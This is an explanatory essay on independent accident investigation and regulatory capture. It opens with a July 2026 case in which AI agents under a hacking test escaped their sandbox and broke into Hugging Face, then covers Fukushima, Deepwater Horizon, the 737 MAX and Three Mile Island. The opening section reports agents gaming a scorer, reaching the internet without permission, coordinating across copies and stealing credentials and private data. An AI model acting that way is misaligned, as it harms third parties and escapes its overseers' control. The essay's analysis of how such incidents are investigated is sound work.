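# Independent statutory investigations of AI incidents and the danger of regulatory capture

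## What an independent statutory investigation is

An independent statutory investigation is an inquiry into an accident by a body that was created and given its powers by law, and that doesn't take orders from the industry involved or the agency that regulates it. The investigators look for causes to prevent the same thing from happening again. The best-known such body is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and publishes its findings. The United States has a similar board for chemical accidents, but it had none for AI in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

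### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how good two of its models were at hacking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research prototype for internal use. The test, a set of problems called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents. Each copy acted by itself over many steps, running programs and reading the results, in a closed environment that should have kept it away from the internet and the other copies. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI also ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products, as it explained when it first admitted to the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

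Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose platform for sharing AI models and datasets has more than 18 million developers as users. The agents ran their own commands on its production servers, collected credentials and copied private data and code.

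OpenAI's first explanation of the motive did not hold up. On July 21 it wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts (the records of what each agent read, wrote, reasoned and did) and found that the agents could already produce the answers. They lacked a way to make those answers look honestly earned to the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Someone who believed OpenAI's explanation would have locked up the answer key, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers.

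Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring before OpenAI noticed it, and Hugging Face staff stopped it. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that it had contacted law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about other activity on OpenAI's network. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had learned of the breach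 about a week after it happened.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the security holes it knew of, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, one day before the events that led to the Hugging Face incident.

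Almost all of this comes from documents that the two companies chose to publish, or from researchers whom OpenAI let in. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI said in the Guardian that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts and examine OpenAI's conduct (relayed in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general later opened investigations, and some of them can force a company to hand over documents. But each office has its legal powers for a particular purpose, and none of them exists to find the causes of accidents.

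### Four kinds of inquiry

In a company review, the company investigates itself. OpenAI's review used outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and produced a 37-page technical report on August 26, five weeks after the admission. An outsider would probably have taken longer, because the company's engineers know the systems and need nobody's permission to read the logs. The report is also franker than one might expect, since the embarrassing dates above come from OpenAI.

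But OpenAI also chose which questions the report would answer. It limited the report to technical lessons and left its handling of such incidents to a separate, continuing review. The decisions of June 27 and July 7 seem to belong to that second review. Forlini noticed that the report omits the prompt the researchers gave the agents. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, had sent OpenAI a list of questions in August, and in a second letter Casar (2026) complained that many were still unanswered. These included how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorization, what OpenAI had to say about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and how it had rated the danger of these models before testing them. Casar had also asked for the logs, but OpenAI did not release them, and a letter from one congressman could not compel it to.

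Unlike Casar's letter, a subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, which a court can enforce. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) served one on OpenAI in August, demanding records about what it called the "July 2026 Intrusion". This began an enforcement investigation, in which a regulator, prosecutor or attorney general examines whether somebody broke a law. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated consumer protection law.

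Such an investigator can get files that a company would never volunteer, but has reason to stop once the legal question is settled. A company can cause an accident without breaking any law, and few laws deal with what an AI company does in its own test environment. The investigator may also form a judgment before seeing the evidence. The attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), referred to the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" before the documents had arrived. That may turn out to be right, but a company that reads it will answer through its lawyers.

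*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns of the opposite mistake. It argues that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did are building the company's defense for it, because the accident then looks novel and unforeseeable. The paper would have them begin with the managers: who set the rules, who saw the alerts, and who decided to carry on. This is good advice for establishing liability, but preventing the next accident also requires understanding the model's behavior. A complete account of the causes has to include both the impossible tasks, which help explain why agents looked for a way to cheat, and the restart on July 7, which helps explain why they had the opportunity.

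A criminal case is narrower still, because a prosecutor has to prove a particular offense against a particular defendant. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, the government must generally show that the defendant knowingly or intentionally got into a computer without authorization. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said that he would not look to a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer Johnson interviewed, thought that after several such incidents, a company could no longer use the excuse that it did not know what its agents might do.

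In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see more room for a prosecution. One clause of the act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as reckless. They also cite a 1991 appeals court decision upholding the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. Neither point quite establishes intentional access. Recklessness applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor still has to show that the access was intentional, and the man in the 1991 case had released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay where they were. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how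 to measure intent when an AI system breaks in.

Whoever is right about the statute, the argument is about what somebody knew and intended. If prosecutors decline to bring charges, the public may learn nothing from their work. If they do bring charges, everyone who was on call that summer has a reason to say as little as possible. The threat of prosecution also affects what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to loosen a safeguard before making it, since a written risk analysis can serve as a defense. This is sensible advice, but it means a later investigator will be reading documents written with a prosecutor in mind.

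A safety investigation seeks the causes of an accident in order to prevent the next one, without deciding guilt or liability. An NTSB investigation ends with a statement of the "probable cause" and a set of recommendations. If such investigators had gone to OpenAI, they would have asked why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test on June 27, and what OpenAI had told those staff to watch for. They would also have asked why, as OpenAI reports, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July what the agents' message board meant. The answers may well explain why the accident happened, even if nobody committed a crime or breached consumer law.

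This kind of inquiry neither punishes nor compensates anyone, so it cannot replace the other three. It is also slow. The accident reports that the NTSB's board approved between 2016 and 2020 took an average of 20.3 months from event to publication, according to figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Reauthorization* (2022). An airliner will still be flying after 20 months, but an AI company will probably have replaced the model before the report comes out.

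Governments have two ways of organizing safety investigations. A standing board, such as the NTSB, is a permanent body with its own staff that investigates accidents as they occur. An ad hoc commission is a temporary body that a government or parliament creates to investigate one accident and then dissolves. A standing board has trained people on call when an accident happens, while a commission still has to find its members and usually obtain its legal powers.

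### Why aviation separated the investigator from the regulator

The United States took almost fifty years to create a fully separate investigator for aviation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the job of finding the causes of crashes to the Department of Commerce, which also licensed pilots and aircraft. The job passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940 and to the new NTSB in 1967, which Congress called independent but placed inside the Department of Transportation. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces these moves through the last one, in 1974, when Congress voted to take the board out of the department.

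U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975) explains that the board has to examine the practices and regulations of the agencies that oversee transport, and so must be free to reach conclusions "critical of or adverse to any such agency or its officials". Before an airliner crashes, the regulator has approved its design, licensed its crew, set the rules for its maintenance and sent inspectors to check. After the crash, each of those acts is a possible cause. If the regulator also runs the investigation, its officials have to decide whether to write down that they or their colleagues helped cause the crash.

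Congress took the board's independence seriously. The act lets the board ask the Secretary of Transportation to investigate certain accidents on its behalf, but not when someone alleges wrongdoing or neglect by the federal government.

Many NTSB investigations produce more recommendations to the regulator than to anyone else, according to an article from inside the NTSB in InterPilot (2017), a magazine for airline pilots. This doesn't necessarily mean the regulator did something wrong, since it is the natural recipient because it can change the rules for every airline at once. Still, an investigator who sends so many recommendations to one agency should not work for it. International rules have also moved toward independence. In February 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, adopted a change that provides for independent accident investigation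 authorities, according to the same article.

Even an honest and competent regulator has this conflict of interest. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, makes the conflict worse because the regulator then has an interest in shielding the industry's mistakes from scrutiny as well as its own. An industry that can capture a regulator can also try to capture a separate investigator.

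So far, the argument applies only partly to AI. No federal regulator had approved OpenAI's test environment, so after July 2026 there was no approval to cover up. Once a government begins to license models or certify safeguards, its own decisions become possible causes of an incident. It would be easier to set up a separate investigator before licensing or certification begins than after.

### The six working parts

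An independent statutory investigation has six parts: a trigger, evidence, powers, independence, blame rules and recommendations. Lawmakers can get any one of them wrong even if they get the others right.

The trigger is the event that opens an investigation. Under the 1974 act, a railroad accident qualifies if it kills someone, does substantial property damage or involves a passenger train. Nobody died at Hugging Face and no building burned, so a law for AI needs a different threshold. The evidence in an AI accident is mostly logs, transcripts and the model itself, and an investigation needs rules that stop people from destroying them. While containing the incident, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines that its agents had compromised. Any good security team would do the same, but it destroys evidence unless someone has copied the disks first.

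An investigation's powers are its legal means of getting evidence from people who don't want to hand it over. The most important is the subpoena, but they also include the right to enter premises and question staff. Its independence depends on factors such as who appoints, pays and can dismiss the investigators.

Blame rules determine how others may use what the investigators learn. Whoever advised on June 27 that the test could continue will speak more freely if Alabama cannot use the conversation in its case against the company, though Alabama then loses a source. An investigation ends with recommendations, and the NTSB has less power at this stage than its reputation suggests. It can recommend changes to a regulator or an airline but cannot order them, so much depends on whether the recipient has to respond.

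## Regulatory capture and the Fukushima findings

Protecting investigators from capture by the industry requires some understanding of how industries capture agencies. A ban on gifts, for example, does not help an agency that gets all its facts from the companies it inspects. One of the most detailed official accounts of capture comes from Japan, where a commission created by parliament concluded in July 2012 that the power companies had captured the nuclear regulators. The commission's evidence is strong on some points but limited on others.

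### How capture works

The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. ProMarket (2022) traces it to a study of electricity regulation he did with Claire Friedland, which found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. If consumers weren't benefiting, someone else probably was, and Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

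Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to an industry of ten firms and costs 100 million customers a dollar each. On average, a firm has $10 million a year at stake and will pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly any customer will notice the missing dollar. Stigler drew on another economist, Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot to gain organize more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Such a small group can lobby, pay for election campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office (ProMarket, 2021), all of which can be legal.

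Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article and that he claimed too much. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's argument, summarized in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can protect the public and still favor big companies. For instance, drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and works, which a large company can afford much more easily than a small one.

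Stigler mostly had in mind industries that want regulation, often because it keeps competitors out. A company that runs nuclear reactors is more likely to want fewer safety rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use the term corrosive capture for cases where industry gets regulation weakened. The stakes are divided in much the same way as in Stigler's cases. The operator pays the full cost of a higher sea wall, while the benefit is spread thinly across everyone who lives nearby, most of whom don't know the wall is too low.

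An industry can also capture a regulator by knowing more than it does. The regulator relies on a power company to tell it where the pipes run and what the company's engineers have calculated. Even an honest official can't order repairs to a weakness that nobody has mentioned. If the company says a new rule is technically impossible, the official needs an expert to dispute the claim, and most of the experts may work for the company. Casar faced a similar problem when he wrote to OpenAI in 2026, because only the company held the logs.

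Capture can also happen through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees. An official who hopes to work for a power company in five years has a reason not to annoy it now. The Japanese call the retirement of officials into such jobs *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, counted 68 former officials who had taken jobs at power companies over the previous fifty years. The number alone doesn't prove much. Companies also hire people who have shown that they know the rules, so an ambitious inspector may decide to be tough. And an agency that refuses to hire anyone from the industry may have no one who understands reactors. To prove capture by this route, an investigator has to find decisions that would have been different without the jobs.

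The law professor James Kwak described a subtler route, cultural capture, in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, which deals with bank regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. Kwak argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially, even when they expect nothing in return. An official who has never accepted a favor from the industry may still worry about sounding amateurish if he brings up an enormous tsunami in a room full of senior engineers. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who has deferred to the industry looks much like one who has changed his mind after hearing a good argument.

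### The regulators and the utilities

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel stays hot after shutdown, and cooling it requires electricity. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators, the seawater pumps, much of the plant's wiring and some of its batteries. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

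Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which had the legal power to demand documents. NAIIC interviewed 1,167 people in six months. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), the English summary that most foreign readers know, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, differs from the summary in some important places. Where they conflict, the Japanese version is the official one, as NAIIC (2012) stated when it published the translations.

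Japan had two nuclear safety bodies. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the Cabinet Office, wrote the safety guidelines. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of METI, dealt with the power companies.

A dispute over evacuation planning illustrates why NISA's place in the ministry mattered. In 2006 the NSC began work on bringing Japan's emergency guidelines up to the international standard. NISA objected that the new standard would make residents anxious, and worried that their anxiety might hinder a government program to burn plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The NSC couldn't persuade NISA that the standard would help protect residents, and in effect shelved the revision. The NSC was about to take it up in earnest when the accident happened. Nothing in NAIIC's account suggests that NISA needed a power company to ask it to weigh the ministry's program against an evacuation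 plan.

The power companies made many requests on other matters, mostly through their lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC). NAIIC's best evidence concerns severe accidents, meaning those worse than a plant's designers had planned for. An NSC panel decided in 1991 to leave preparations for them to the operators. The operators then planned for internal problems such as human error and equipment faults, but not for earthquakes or tsunamis. Their emergency equipment also did not have to meet the standards for a plant's ordinary safety equipment, and some of it was weaker, so it was likely to fail before the equipment it was supposed to replace.

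Around 2010 the regulators began to move toward binding rules on severe accidents, as other countries had done. The utilities drew up positions for their talks with the regulators, and NAIIC repeatedly found the same two aims in them. The utilities wanted to keep new rules from weakening them in court, and from forcing them to refit existing reactors in a way that cut their running time. These positions are among the most direct evidence the commission found of the industry trying to influence its own regulation.

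NAIIC also concluded that the regulators knew less than the utilities and that TEPCO used its greater knowledge against them. But even without lobbying, the regulators had a reason to resist stricter rules. They had approved these plants and told the public that they were safe, and a stricter rule could help anti-nuclear campaigners argue in court that the old approvals were wrong.

### Earthquakes, tsunamis and blackouts

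TEPCO had built the oldest reactors at the plant to withstand shaking of 265 gal, a little over a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In 2006 the NSC tightened its earthquake guideline, and NISA told every operator to check its plants against the new version. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report on one reactor that used a much higher figure, 600 gal, and NISA accepted it the next year. The report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other components important to safety.

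The final report was due in June 2009, but NAIIC discovered that TEPCO had privately moved the date to January 2016. TEPCO already knew from its unfinished calculations that the plant needed a lot of reinforcement, yet it had done none at Units 1 to 3 by the day of the earthquake. In its account of the checks, TEPCO acknowledged that critics had questioned whether the work ever started. NISA also knew that the plant needed strengthening, but it never enforced the deadline or ordered the work, and treated both as matters for the company.

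This is good evidence of weak supervision, but the missing reinforcements may not have caused the meltdowns. NAIIC thought the shaking might have opened a small leak in Unit 1's cooling system. It noted that workers had seen water pouring out on the fourth floor of the reactor building, and that one emergency generator might have failed before the wave arrived. Nobody could go inside to check. Japan's new nuclear regulator reviewed these points in 2014 and concluded that the tsunami caused the loss of emergency power. If that is right, the unfinished earthquake checks are evidence of weak regulation more than a cause of the accident.

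The tsunami evidence is more damaging. By 2006, TEPCO and NISA both knew that a wave higher than the plant's ground level would knock out all its power, and that a smaller wave that still exceeded the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores. NAIIC traced this knowledge to their joint study meetings and found that neither had grounds for thinking such a wave sufficiently unlikely.

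The official estimate came from a method developed by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had been deeply involved in writing it, through a process that outsiders could not follow, and NISA adopted the method without examining it closely. NISA also reviewed the plants' tsunami defenses in private and kept no records. TEPCO cited a low estimate of how often large tsunamis occur as a reason not to act, but when a full probabilistic assessment might have required action, it objected that the technique was too uncertain.

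TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the site, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. The company gave NISA that figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, which was too late for NISA to act on it. But NISA had known for about five years that the plant was vulnerable to a tsunami, and had never given TEPCO specific instructions to fix the problem. A separate government inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, also judged the precautions inadequate in its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*. *Why Fukushima was preventable* argues that the plant would have survived if its design had matched the best current practice, and notes that European countries had strengthened their plants after a flood at a French one in 1999.

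A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Since 1993 the NSC had held that operators didn't need to prepare for a long one, because it was unlikely and the plants could cope. NAIIC found that the operators had written this justification at the regulator's request. The English summary attributes the request to NISA, but the Japanese report attributes it to the NSC. The difference matters because the NSC was outside METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On this point it behaved no better than NISA, which was inside METI, so moving NISA to another ministry would not have been enough to prevent capture.

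According to the NAIIC summary, NISA failed to answer several requests for the evidence, and the commission had to use its legal right to demand it. NAIIC also learned from testimony at its hearings that the NSC had knowingly accepted that Japan had only three layers of defense against a nuclear accident, when international guidance called for five.

One of NISA's worst failures doesn't look like capture, because the power companies can hardly have lobbied against safety measures that NISA never told them about. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US nuclear regulator told American plants to prepare equipment and training for a complete loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but didn't pass them on. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them.

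### Was it capture?

Under Carpenter and Moss's demanding test, regulation is captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry intended this and worked for it. NAIIC's evidence on severe accidents nearly meets this test. It shows that the industry put its aims in writing and ran a lobbying campaign, and that rules on severe accidents still did not exist in March 2011. On blackouts, the operators wrote the argument for the rule that suited them, but the regulator had invited them to.

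The evidence on earthquakes and tsunamis shows that TEPCO delayed and NISA allowed it. Why NISA did so is a matter of interpretation. It may have given in to pressure, lacked the experts to argue back, or wanted to protect its own past approvals. Probably all three played a part, and NAIIC had no way of measuring how much each contributed.

The Japanese report is a little more cautious than the English about calling this regulatory capture. Its main conclusion is that the regulators and the regulated had swapped places, so that supervision collapsed. A footnote adds that "regulatory capture" can also explain what happened. Elsewhere, however, the report states that the regulators had become captives. The English summary calls the relationship a "typical example" of capture.

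It isn't clear who captured whom. NAIIC described TEPCO as obeying and relying on METI, and attributed TEPCO's power over NISA to the company's close ties to the ministry. Japan's government had backed nuclear power since the oil shocks of the 1970s to secure its energy supply, so it might well have preferred a lenient regulator even if FEPC had never existed. Other public bodies also resisted safety planning. After an earthquake in 2007, NISA tried to plan for a simultaneous natural disaster and nuclear accident, but other government agencies and some of the towns that hosted plants objected to the burden.

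This distinction matters when designing an investigator. Limits on lobbying would have helped with severe accidents, but would have done nothing about the American anti-terrorism measures or the plutonium program, because there the problem was inside the government.

### "Made in Japan"

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the physician who chaired NAIIC, gave foreign readers a broader explanation in his preface to the English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and wrote that its fundamental causes lay in "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", including reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, groupism and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have produced the same result.

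Japanese readers got a different preface, without the phrase "Made in Japan" or the list of national traits. In it, Kurokawa wrote about nearly fifty years of one-party rule and about ministries and companies that hired graduates in yearly batches, promoted them by seniority and kept them for life. He argued that people who rose through such a system came to see it as their mission to follow precedent and defend the organization. He mentioned a Japanese "mindset", but described it as the habit of taking these arrangements for granted. This explanation is easier to act on than one that blames groupism, because parliament and employers could change the arrangements.

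Foreign journalists worked from the English version of the report. Banks put "made in Japan" in the headline of *The Fukushima accident*, a news item for Physics World. Others read the same report as blaming particular people, as in Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*.

Gerald Curtis, a Columbia University political scientist who had studied Japan for decades, criticized the cultural explanation in the Financial Times a few days after the report came out. He called it a cop-out because it lets everyone avoid responsibility, when the people in charge had choices and made bad ones. He also pointed out that the report's harsh criticism of the authorities was itself written by Japanese people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Japanese are reflexively obedient.

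Kurokawa could reply, with some justice, that explaining a decision doesn't excuse it and that a safety investigation isn't supposed to assign blame. There is also some evidence of deference, since NAIIC found that during the accident TEPCO put the wishes of the prime minister's office ahead of those of its own engineers at the plant. Some of the problems were not limited to nuclear power. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a private inquiry that returned to the accident ten years later, argued that in the COVID-19 pandemic Japan again lacked an effective command structure and had a bureaucracy that could not switch quickly to emergency mode, though neither problem is quite the same as obedience.

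But if national culture was the fundamental cause, other Japanese operators should have made the same mistakes, and some didn't. The Tohoku Electric Power Company had built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicenter, nearly 15 meters above the sea, and the plant shut down safely. At Tokai Daini, farther south, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, which kept enough of the pumps dry to cool the reactor. NISA, which allowed TEPCO to do nothing, also regulated these two operators and didn't stop them from doing more. The comparison therefore also counts against any account in which capture alone determined the outcome.

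Even inside TEPCO, people did not always obey orders. The day after the tsunami, headquarters ordered the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1. He pretended to comply and told his staff to keep pumping.

Culture is a better explanation in the narrower sense that safety engineers use, where "safety culture" means the way an organization treats safety when it conflicts with cost or schedule. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important contributing factor, and drew lessons for American plants. TEPCO's central risk meetings fit this finding. They covered the risks of losing public trust and of reactors running less often, but NAIIC found that they never listed a severe accident as a risk, an omission that companies in any country could make.

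### Two American failures

Two American disasters suggest that the causes of Fukushima were not fundamentally Japanese, because regulators in a country known for questioning authority were prone to the same failures. These cases cannot show how common capture is in either country, since both disasters are famous for the regulator's failure.

On April 20, 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, was responsible for the safety of offshore rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill found that revenue had come before safety, and that the agency's staff lacked the training and resources to keep up with deepwater drilling. NISA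 was in a similar position inside METI, except that the American agency did both jobs itself.

The lobbying was also similar. In 1991 the agency proposed requiring operators to run a formal safety management system. The industry preferred a voluntary standard written by its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. There was still no binding rule when the well blew out nearly twenty years later.

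The drilling regulator also provides direct evidence of a revolving door, which is hard to find elsewhere. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at an office in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. That office did not oversee Deepwater Horizon, so the case shows that inspectors could be compromised, but not that this caused the blowout.

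Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but US law allows it to delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing therefore pays the people who check its design on the FAA's behalf.

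Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA would need an enormous staff to repeat their work. The same gap in knowledge makes delegation dangerous, because the FAA depends on Boeing to tell it what has changed. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, and key FAA officials did not understand how the software had changed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews would need. Calling this deception capture would be a stretch, because a regulator that has been lied to may be badly informed without being on the industry's side.

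Other parts of the 737 MAX case look more like regulatory capture, and they happened without one-party rule or lifetime employment. The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX, from September 2020, described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts after Boeing objected. In one case, the experts wanted better protection for the rudder cable, which debris from an exploding engine could cut. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. These employees knew they were supposed to judge independently of Boeing, their employer.

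## Commissions set up after nuclear accidents

When an accident has discredited the regulator, a government can hand the investigation to an ad hoc commission of outsiders. Whoever chooses the members, finds them a staff and sets the deadline can influence the result. The United States set up such a commission after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four separate teams investigated the Fukushima accident, which gives a rare chance to compare investigations of the same event.

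### The Kemeny Commission

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as it should, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although very little radiation got out and nobody died.

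Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of twelve and gave it six months to investigate. Its chair was John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other members included a professor of nuclear engineering, the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union and a woman who lived near the plant. Kemeny (1979) recalled in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* that the members' views ranged from strongly for nuclear power to strongly against it.

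Carter could create the commission by executive order, but he needed Congress to give it the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Congress passed the law on May 21 and Carter signed it two days later. By then the accident was eight weeks old, and the commission had used almost a quarter of its time. The staff then took more than 150 depositions (interviews under oath) and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages, according to *Commission Operations and Methodology* by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission also held 12 days of public hearings.

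The operators made serious mistakes, but the commission looked beyond the control room to what other people had known. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut off the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then wrote a memo urging the company to send its customers clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also pointed out the danger of such a mistake. Neither warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island by the time of the accident, more than a year later. Companies rarely volunteer internal memos like the engineer's, which is a good reason to give a commission subpoena power.

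The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with the organization, staff and attitudes it then had. It found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also thought that years without a serious accident had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident (NAIIC) reached a similar view of Japan's regulators.

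The members of the Three Mile Island commission never agreed on whether to stop building reactors. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979), the record of a hearing held the day after the commission reported, includes a joint supplemental statement by six members and five individual statements. Their disagreement probably made the verdict on the NRC more persuasive, since nobody could dismiss it as the work of the nuclear industry's opponents.

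That verdict may not have required an outside commission. The NRC hired its own investigator, the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, and his January 1980 report was about as harsh. But Rogovin was also an outsider, and Kemeny's commission had already condemned the agency in public, so a milder report would have looked like a whitewash.

### Four inquiries into Fukushima

Several inquiries investigated the Fukushima accident because the groups involved distrusted one another's. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) traces how each began. Prime Minister Naoto Kan's Cabinet created the first official one on May 24, 2011. Kan wanted an inquiry similar to one he had ordered as health minister in 1996, which examined how his own ministry had let patients receive blood products contaminated with HIV and put much of the blame on the bureaucracy. He chose Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studied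 how things fail, to lead the Fukushima inquiry.

But Kan had run the government's response to the accident, so the committee had to judge his own decisions. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan while the country built its reactors, feared that Kan's party would use the inquiry to blame it. It joined two smaller parties in proposing a commission under the Diet with legal powers. Kan's party hesitated but then agreed, and both houses passed the law unanimously. NAIIC, the commission with the strongest powers, was thus created largely because of party rivalry.

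Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, organized a private inquiry through his new think tank, the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation. It refused donations from anyone directly connected with the accident and avoided partnering with a university, because power companies give universities money. TEPCO put eight employees on its own inquiry and hired seven outside experts to check their work. Genki Yagawa, who headed the outside panel but attended none of the interviews, admitted that the panel had no authority over TEPCO.

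The table draws on Lukner and Sakaki, the inquiries' own reports, and a government summary of NAIIC and the other two inquiries not run by TEPCO.

| | NAIIC | Hatamura committee | Private inquiry | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The heads of both houses, with the Diet's approval | The prime minister | Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation | TEPCO |
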